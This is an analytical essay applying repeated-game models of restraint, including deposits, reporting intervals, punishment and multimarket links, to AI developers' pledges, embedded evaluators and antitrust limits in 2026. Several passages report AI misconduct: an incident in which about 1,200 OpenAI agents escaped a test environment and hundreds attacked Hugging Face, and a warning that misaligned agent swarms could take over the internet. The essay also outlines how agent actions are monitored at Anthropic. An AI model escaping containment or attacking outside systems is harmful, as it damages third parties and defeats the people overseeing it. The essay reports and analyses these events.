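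## Choosing terms that make restraint last longer

Competitors cannot easily change how patient they are or how fast AI improves, but they can choose the terms on which they hold back. Suppose both claims-handling firms have a ρ of 0.5, and that a firm that drops human review keeps a lasting advantage, a, of $3 million a year after its rival retaliates. The longest delay that restraint can survive is then

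L ≤ ln[(T − P − a)/(T − R)]/ρ = ln(9/6)/0.5 ≈ 0.81 years,

or about ten months. With contracts renewed once a year, rivals took 17 months to respond, so restraint fails. Terms can help by shortening the 17 months or by lengthening the ten.

### Reporting more often

In the renewal example, B noticed nothing for 12 months and then took three more to remove its own reviewers. Suppose each firm instead reports every quarter the share of its claims that an employee has read. If A breaches just after a report, B finds out three months later and needs another three to respond. This cuts the delay from 15 months to six, which is short enough for restraint to hold.

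Monthly reports would cut the delay only to four months, because B would still need three months to act. Faster discovery also gives A less time to build up its advantage. If a fell to 1.5, the firms could tolerate a delay of 13 months instead of ten.

Reports don't work if firms can prepare for them. If a report covers only the last week of the quarter, A can drop its review for twelve weeks and restore it for the thirteenth. An auditor who picks claims at random from the whole quarter prevents this, but costs money and needs access to the firm's files. The firms should share no more information than they need. Exchanging planned prices or customer lists would help them raise prices together, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another.

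### Deposits that a breach forfeits

Each firm could also place money with a third party and lose it if it breaches. For a firm with a discount rate of ρ, losing D once is as bad as losing ρD every year, so the condition becomes

L ≤ ln[(T − P − a + ρD)/(T − R)]/ρ.

| Value of the deposit | Longest delay if a = 3 | Longest delay if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | none |
| $3 million | 13 months | 5 months |
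| $6 million | 17 months | 10 months |
| $12 million | 22 months | 17 months |

A deposit of about $6.4 million, less than eight months' earnings under restraint, would therefore sustain restraint at the 17-month delay without any change in reporting. A deposit also helps when a is 6, where neither patience nor fast detection can deter a breach.

The deposit costs a financially sound firm little. If the account pays 4 percent and the firm requires an 11.5 percent return on its capital, a $6.4 million deposit costs it about $0.5 million a year. A start-up that is short of cash may be unable to spare the money, although such firms' restraint most needs support.

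An arbiter also has to decide whether a breach has happened. If the arbiter wrongly finds a breach once every five years on average, an innocent firm loses about $1.3 million a year. Paying the forfeited money to B would compensate B for its lost customers, but it would also give B a reason to accuse A falsely, so a charity or a public fund would be a safer recipient.

### Smaller steps that firms can undo

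The firms could also agree to keep human review for fewer claims. Whether this helps depends on which claims they leave out of the agreement. If every claim is equally profitable to automate, halving the number under human review also halves the gain from a breach, the loss from retaliation and the lasting advantage, so the longest delay stays at ten months.

The result changes if the remaining claims are the hardest to automate. In the layoff model with rising integration costs, halving the restraint cut the gain from a breach to a quarter but the later loss only to half. If the same holds here, joint restraint earns each firm $8.5 million a year, a lone breach earns $10 million, joint breach still earns $4 million, and the gain from a breach, a, halves to $1.5 million. The longest delay rises to ln(4.5/1.5)/0.5, or 2.2 years, but each firm earns $1.5 million a year less than it would under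 fuller restraint.

Firms can extend an agreement in small steps as they gain confidence in each other. But small breaches are the hardest to detect, so the agreement may also erode one step at a time.

Other terms would directly reduce the lasting advantage. The firms could move reviewers to other work instead of dismissing them, so that either firm could restore its review within weeks. They could also agree that whichever firm gets ahead must wait. If waiting removed A's advantage entirely, the longest delay in the two-firm example would be 17 months, the same as with a $6 million deposit. The leader also waits in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. It advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. That leader waits because going further is dangerous, but a claims-handling firm faces no such danger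 and would need another reason to wait.

### Punishment with a way back

Permanent retaliation deters breaches best, but a single mistake then ends restraint for good. The next table shows what the firms gain and lose by limiting how long retaliation lasts. The second column assumes that there are no false alarms and that A loses its advantage once restraint returns. The other columns assume that a false alarm starts retaliation once every five years of restraint, on average.

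| Length of retaliation | Longest delay | Average yearly earnings (later years count for less) | Long-run share of time without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 9.2 | 17% |
| 3 years | 8 months | 8.6 | 38% |
| Permanent | 10 months | 8.3 | 100% |

Firms that report quarterly, and so respond within six months, could limit retaliation to three years and still deter a breach, but one year would be too short. Shorter reporting intervals therefore allow milder punishment, because firms that find breaches quickly can forgive them sooner.

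The terms for returning to restraint also have to remove the gain from the breach. If A kept its advantage of 3 after both firms restored review, it would earn 7 in the one year of retaliation and 13 in every later year. However quickly B detected the breach, A would not be deterred. A settlement could make A give back the customers it won, or let B keep delegating for longer than A.

Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, argues that the punishment should be no harsher than deterrence requires, since false alarms will trigger it too. In the model, two sellers share a market that has no demand in some periods, so a seller that sells nothing cannot be sure that its rival undercut it. If there is no demand in a quarter of periods, collusion needs a δ of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. Even under the mildest punishment that works, the sellers then earn a third less than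 they would if they could see each other's prices.

### Links across several markets

Firms that meet in several markets can threaten to retaliate in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out when this helps them collude. In a market where cheating is barely profitable, the threat of retaliation is stronger than it needs to be, and firms can use the excess to support cooperation in a market where cheating is more profitable. Thomas gives an example in which cooperation needs a δ of 0.5 in one market and 0.707 in another, where the per-period discount factor is δ². If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, a δ of 0.618 is enough to sustain cooperation in both.

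Linking two identical markets in this way gains nothing, because neither has deterrence to spare. Suppose A and B also sell fraud-detection software, where a firm that drops review gains only 1 a year until its rival retaliates, then loses 6 a year, and gets no lasting advantage. If a breach in either market led to retaliation in both, A's best breach would be in both at once, gaining 7 a year until B responded and then losing 3 + 6 = 9 a year. The longest delay in B's response that still deters A would rise from ten months to ln(16/7)/0.5 years, or 20 months.

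People do not use links between games as well as the theory assumes. In *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021), 436 students each played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, either both with one partner or each with a different partner. The critical discount factor, the lowest chance of another round at which cooperation can be sustained in theory, was 0.52 in the harder game, 0.11 in the easier one and 0.375 for the two together. When the chance of another round was 0.5, having a single partner should therefore have made cooperation possible in the harder game, but students with one partner cooperated no more than those with two.

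The students did link the games. Among those who had cooperated in both games and then met a breach in only one, 25 percent of those with a single partner then breached in both, compared with 15 percent of those with two partners. But 30 percent of those with a single partner forgave the breach and cooperated in both, compared with 17 percent of those with two. Linking made players more likely to cooperate in both games but also more likely to cooperate in neither, and the two effects cancelled out.

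Montez and colleagues then let another 128 students see the result of the harder game before they chose in the easier one. A player who breached in the harder game could now face retaliation within the same round, which lowered the critical discount factor for cooperating in both games to about 0.06. Average cooperation still did not rise. Firms that link markets might stagger their reporting dates so that breaches can be punished sooner, but this experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit.

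Links can also do harm. Below a δ of 0.375, the students could have sustained cooperation in the easier game alone, but a threat covering both games would have destroyed it. Links also spread false alarms. Thomas supposes that each of two markets has a one in four chance of a bad shock that ends cooperation there. If the firms keep the markets separate, there is a 6 percent chance that cooperation ends in both. If a shock in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance rises to 44 percent.

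These links may also raise prices for customers. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, show that firms in several markets can also collude by staying out of each other's territory. If A left car insurers to B and B left home insurers to A, neither firm would have much reason to cut its reviewers or its prices.

### Ending without a date

A fixed expiry date causes an agreement that might otherwise last to unravel. Suppose the two firms sign a two-year agreement and expect both to drop review when it expires. In the earlier endgame calculation, A did better by restraining to the end than by breaching at once only if at least 2L remained. If A also keeps an advantage of 3 until the expiry date, that minimum rises to 3L. Even with quarterly reports and a response time of six months, A gains from a breach when fewer than 18 months remain, which happens six months after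 signing.

The firms could instead let the agreement continue until one of them leaves, and set dates for revising its terms. They need those revisions because better AI raises the temptation to breach. They could also extend the agreement every year so that it always has at least two years to run. If one firm refused to extend it, the other would have open warning that restraint was about to unravel and could prepare.

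Companies could also tie the end of their commitments to an event. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies that made safety commitments to the US government in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This avoids a known last day as long as nobody can predict when the event will happen. It also avoids a gap between the commitments and the regulations that replace them. But a company that expects no such regulations has promised restraint indefinitely, which may make it more inclined to revise the promise.

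### Sharing technology as a reward

A leader can offer a rival something in return for holding back, instead of threatening it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a bargain in which the leader offers technology. In the model, two states add to their stocks of AI knowledge by doing research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery may be the decisive one that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting benefit and its rival a lasting loss, but neither state can tell in advance which one will be.

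Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. If either side cheats, the sharing stops and the race resumes permanently. Only the laggard holds back, so the bargain removes the competition but lets the technology advance.

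In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, but not so valuable that both sides always race. The decisive discovery must also be unlikely to come soon, and the stakes must be high. When they cut the loss from finishing second from 4 to 1, no gap worked, because the leader no longer had enough to lose from a race.

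Sharing technology can sustain the laggard's restraint when paying money cannot. If the leader made regular payments instead, the gap would grow until the leader no longer needed the laggard's restraint. The laggard could foresee that the payments would stop and would start racing before then. The leader could foresee that too, so the deal would fail from the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal. Regular payments can still work when discoveries are rare, because the gap then grows slowly.

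The bargain can hold without full monitoring. Even if the laggard can research in secret, it may have no reason to, for example when the decisive discovery is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This version sometimes collapses through bad luck, because a leader that has made no new discoveries may have none left to share.

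Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in 1968 also promised help with civilian nuclear energy. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain, and some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. The comparison also shows how sharing can fail when the shared technology helps the recipient build what the agreement forbids.

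Gan models an extreme case of sharing, in which three AI labs publish all their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would make the frontier they all share more dangerous. Each would therefore choose the pace that is best for all three, putting 0.06 percent of its computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. Real publication is delayed, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals, so it would slow the labs less.

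### What signing a commitment adds

Han and colleagues tested whether public promises help when rivals can already punish unsafe work. They added voluntary commitments to their model of a short AI race, in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Before each race, two developers can agree to be safe. The agreement counts only if both accept, and the other developer or an institution can slow down anyone who breaks it.

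The developers in the model use five strategies:

- Some sign, keep their word and punish cheaters, but work unsafely if the other refuses to sign.
- Some do the same but leave the punishing to others.
- Some sign and then cheat.
- Some refuse to sign and work unsafely.
- Some refuse to sign but work safely anyway.

Signing separates the developers into signatories and non-signatories before the race begins. In the earlier case with a 60 percent chance of disaster, an unsafe developer earns about 60 a step against a rival that always stays safe, compared with 50 when both are safe. Against a signatory that responds to a refusal by working unsafely too, it earns only about 30, so refusing to sign no longer gives it an advantage.

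Voluntary commitments also protect developers from needless punishment. When the chance of disaster is below a third, unsafe work earns developers more. If they could punish all unsafe work while losing little themselves, they would eliminate it even at these low risks, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Under voluntary commitments, developers who openly refuse to sign go unpunished. But a disaster in this model destroys only the careless developer's winnings. If it also hurt the public, a rule that let developers opt out would allow too much risk.

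Commitments fail when punishment is weak. In the favorable case, punishing slows a safe developer by 0.3 and the cheater by 1, so the punisher moves at 0.7, the cheater moves at 0.5, and the punisher wins. If punishing slows both by 1, the punisher stops while the cheater keeps going, and developers who sign and then cheat become established. An institution outside the race can punish cheaters without slowing any safe developer, but when it slows cheaters by only 0.5, unsafe work becomes more common again in the cases where safety would be best for everyone.

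The model assumes that somebody can discover a cheater and slow it down, but most promises by AI companies include no way to do this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that leading labs revise their commitments unilaterally, that they have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions, and that when one lab lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Such promises resemble signing without punishment, the case in which cheaters do best.

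The penalty would have to be large. Gan estimates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race, before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A lab racing on its own would require 0.083, 33 times as much, so each lab would gain by leaving a voluntary pledge to go slowly.

A commitment also has to limit whatever determines who wins the contest. Gan considers a rule that makes every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, but does not limit its speed. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking computing power away from customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

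## Applying the method to frontier AI developers in 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI models can delegate the work of building their next models to AI systems, which can write the code, run the experiments and suggest what to try next. A developer that allows this with little human review may improve its models faster than rivals that keep researchers in charge.

### How much research Claude leads

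In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development the company delegates to its model Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It did none of the work at AL5.

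Anthropic derived these figures from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: developers have no standard method, and AI may be a poor judge of AI's work.

The index also doesn't measure human review directly. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 of those a week reached a person. Researchers also see the results of the work they supervise, so the 50 transcripts understate their involvement, but few people can be following the agents' work step by step.

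No developer has promised to keep to a particular level, so the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent was not a breach. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on their pace, which suggests that Anthropic isn't yet holding them down.

### From conditional offers to matching pledges

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said that they would slow down if others did. Each offered to follow a conditional strategy, but neither specified a level of restraint, a date or a way of checking. If everyone waits for someone else to start, such offers won't slow the race.

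In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions for developing stronger models. It had previously pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because it no longer promises to restrain itself alone, it avoids the risk of earning S, the payoff for restraint when the other side breaches. Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

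An open letter in July added to the public calls for restraint, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it. An accident that month probably mattered more. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training and slowed its wider development. This restraint was a response to OpenAI's own failure, not to a rival's actions.

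*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposes three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other developers did. Evaluators don't slow development, so Anthropic gave up little by going first. The step is useful because it makes later restraint visible, and Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

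Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that developers should pace themselves and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's reply resembles tit-for-tat because he copied a rival's cooperative move, but that move did not limit the speed of development.

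President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, since a company could keep it without giving anyone the access an employee has. A company that found the September 12 pledge too burdensome could now meet an easier standard.

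### What the companies have done since October

Anthropic began to keep its pledge on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

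METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system in which evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a breach is harder to find if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators.

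On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, though they plausibly satisfy the White House accord. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

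The first announced step to slow the pace of development itself came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and said that Anthropic, without waiting for such legislation, had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready.

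Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making the next one more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. No company broke a promise by releasing these models, because none had promised to stop. The releases are also poor evidence about delegation, because a developer can release models quickly while its researchers review everything.

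| Pledge | State at the start of December 2026 | Who could expose a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down if others do (Hassabis, Amodei) | Untested, because nobody set a level or date | Nobody |
| Evaluators with employee-like access (Anthropic) | Kept with METR | METR |
| The same access (Altman, for OpenAI) | Partly kept, through a narrower pilot | Four assessors, within OpenAI's terms |
| An outside auditor or evaluator (White House accord) | Apparently kept by Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, but nobody can enforce it |
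| Delay the next model until January (Anthropic) | Under way, on Anthropic's word | METR, if it chooses to look |

The delay shows that these moves are hard to interpret, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that waits to improve security from one whose chips arrived late. METR could probably tell the difference at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the announced work by Apollo, METR and Goodfire concerns misbehavior, monitoring and the inner workings of models, so it may reveal little about how much of the company's research AI leads.

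### Where agreement becomes illegal

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by negotiating a common limit, but the law discourages such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without weighing their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

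Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be restricting the quality or pace of what they produce. Safety reasons would then probably not justify the agreement in court. A promise to slow down together is legally much riskier than a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research, but Holland & Knight find that it offers only partial protection.

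Amodei's essay acknowledges the problem and suggests government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. A lawsuit followed nine days after he published it. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The public promises the companies had matched by then were about evaluators, not speed, so the plaintiffs may need evidence of further coordination. But a class action that survives the early stages is expensive even for innocent defendants, and that prospect makes conversations about pace riskier.

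Developers' need for an antitrust exemption is disputed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed one, and many of them wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies instead. The Justice Department, for example, can review a proposed agreement and state whether it intends to challenge it. One expert, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. Another thought that any explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance. The panel was small and anonymous, so its views are weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

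The law thus favors the kind of restraint that is hardest to sustain. A developer that slows down on its own, expecting rivals to notice and do the same, has made no agreement. But cartels that had an organization for adjusting their terms lasted longer, and people in experiments cooperated far more when they could talk. A plaintiff can also present a public offer and a rival's matching reply as an agreement.

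A statute would avoid the problem, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill that the White House dislikes.

### Four inputs and their ranges

This section estimates whether restraint would be in each company's interest without a law or an agreement. Restraint here means waiting for people to study each new model before it works on its successor, and a breach means secretly skipping the wait. Nobody outside the companies knows the payoffs, so the estimate uses those of the claims-handling firms. A company earns 10 a year under joint restraint, 16 if it alone breaches and 4 under joint breach. The estimate then varies the inputs for which there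 is some evidence from 2026.

| Input | Favorable to restraint | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hold back | 2 | 6 or more |
| Detection delay, L | 3 months | 12 months |
| Lasting advantage from a breach, a | 0 | 6 or more a year |
| Endgame hazard, κ | 0.12 a year | 0.35 a year |

The low number of players is based on Alberto's view, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. The high number counts the signatories of the White House accord, which include Nvidia, mainly a chip seller, and leave out developers in China.

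The delay could be short if developers published reliable figures every month. Anthropic published its August figures in mid-September, and a rival could drop its own waiting rule within days. Without such figures, rivals would have to infer a breach from a surprisingly strong model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data center where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Twelve months is a guess at how long rivals would take to infer a breach.

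On the endgame, Amodei wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two. The range for κ comes from the earlier case, which assumed even odds that AI research would be automated within two years. The lower value is for managers who doubt that such automation would end the competition. Adding κ to the earlier estimates of ρ gives 0.28 to 0.51 for a developer with secure finances and 0.57 to 0.80 for one that might fail to raise money in two years.

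The next table gives the longest detection delay, in months, at which restraint still pays for two such developers.

| Lasting advantage | Secure, κ = 0.12 | Secure, κ = 0.35 | Insecure, κ = 0.12 | Insecure, κ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 or more | none | none | none | none |

If rivals respond to a breach within three months, restraint is worthwhile for nearly every combination with an advantage of 5 or less. If they take a year, it is worthwhile for both developers only when a breach brings little lasting advantage and the endgame is not too close.

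More players make restraint harder, mainly because some of them may not take part. Suppose a third developer never waits and takes customers from the two that do, so that joint restraint earns those two 8 instead of 10. For the secure developer with a κ of 0.12 and an advantage of 3, the longest delay falls from 17 months to five. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that Chinese models are at most six to 12 months behind, which leaves American developers little time to wait. The New Indian Express describes a formal model of a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it fears a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

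### The input that decides the result

The lasting advantage matters most. Moving κ across its range shortens the longest delay for the secure developer by less than half, but moving the advantage from 0 to 6 eliminates restraint. The advantage also depends on the delay, because a hidden breach can keep adding to the lead. Suppose each hidden month adds 0.5 to the breaching developer's later yearly earnings. The secure developer then needs its rivals to respond within nine months when κ is 0.12, and within seven and a half when κ is 0.35. If each hidden month adds 2, the rivals have less than three months to respond even when κ is 0.12.

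A lead that fades is far less dangerous. If an advantage of 6 lasts six months on average, the secure developer could tolerate a delay of more than two years. If developers have stayed within a few months of one another, as Amodei believes, leads have so far faded quickly, and restraint looks feasible even with mediocre monitoring.

But that record dates mostly from before AI led much of the research. Amodei argues that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly builds its own successors, and Anthropic's index rose steeply over the same months. If he is right, an unreviewed lead could now grow where earlier leads faded. The index can't settle this, because it measures how much work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. An analyst could improve the estimate with evidence on that speed, such as how long rivals take to match each new model as the AI-led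 share of research rises.

Fear of a shared disaster could make developers wait even without retaliation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, but the least worried developer would then set the pace. Amodei warns that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this prediction. A rival who shared this doubt would have little reason to slow down.

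Whether developers can sustain a wait also depends on its length. If a developer trains a new generation every six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait takes up 8 percent of the cycle, whereas a 90-day wait would take up half. A rival gains little by skipping a 14-day wait, so that rule should be easy to sustain, but it also provides little time, and outsiders would struggle to notice a violation. A developer that skipped a 90-day wait would gain much more but would leave more traces.

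### Sincere restraint or protected incumbents

Critics see the same moves as an attempt by established companies to protect their position. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a way of raising rivals' costs, since the evaluators that Anthropic accepts voluntarily give it an advantage once the state imposes them on everybody. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could bear such rules, and that new firms and free models would suffer. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

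The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent of the company they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a contract of that size still gives it a reason to please Anthropic. METR's right to publish without approval is a better safeguard, because others could at least criticize a biased report.

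Karpf's other objection bears more directly on the repeated game. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors matter because the government can penalize the bank. METR can only publish its findings, which would deter a breach if customers, investors or rivals acted on them. The evaluators can therefore shorten the detection delay but cannot punish a breach themselves.

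Some of Anthropic's moves don't fit the critics' account well. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and accepted reports it cannot veto. Its six-week delay is long in a race where the leaders are a few months apart. None of these moves binds its rivals. But a company in the lead can delay six weeks more easily than a follower can, and Anthropic announced the delay only after it had raised money from the public.

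Restraint does not need pure motives. The carmakers who limited their exhaust cleaning kept to their arrangement for years because it was profitable. But motive affects how a developer behaves once restraint stops being profitable, and whom it tries to restrain. An incumbent protecting itself would press for rules that burden newcomers and lose interest in limits on its own research. A sincere developer would accept a cost that its rivals avoid.

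Anthropic's next decision will be a small test of the two explanations. If it starts pretraining in January as planned, either could still be true. If it judges its safeguards inadequate and waits again while Google or OpenAI trains a stronger model, its new shareholders will bear the cost, and self-protection will be a much less believable explanation.
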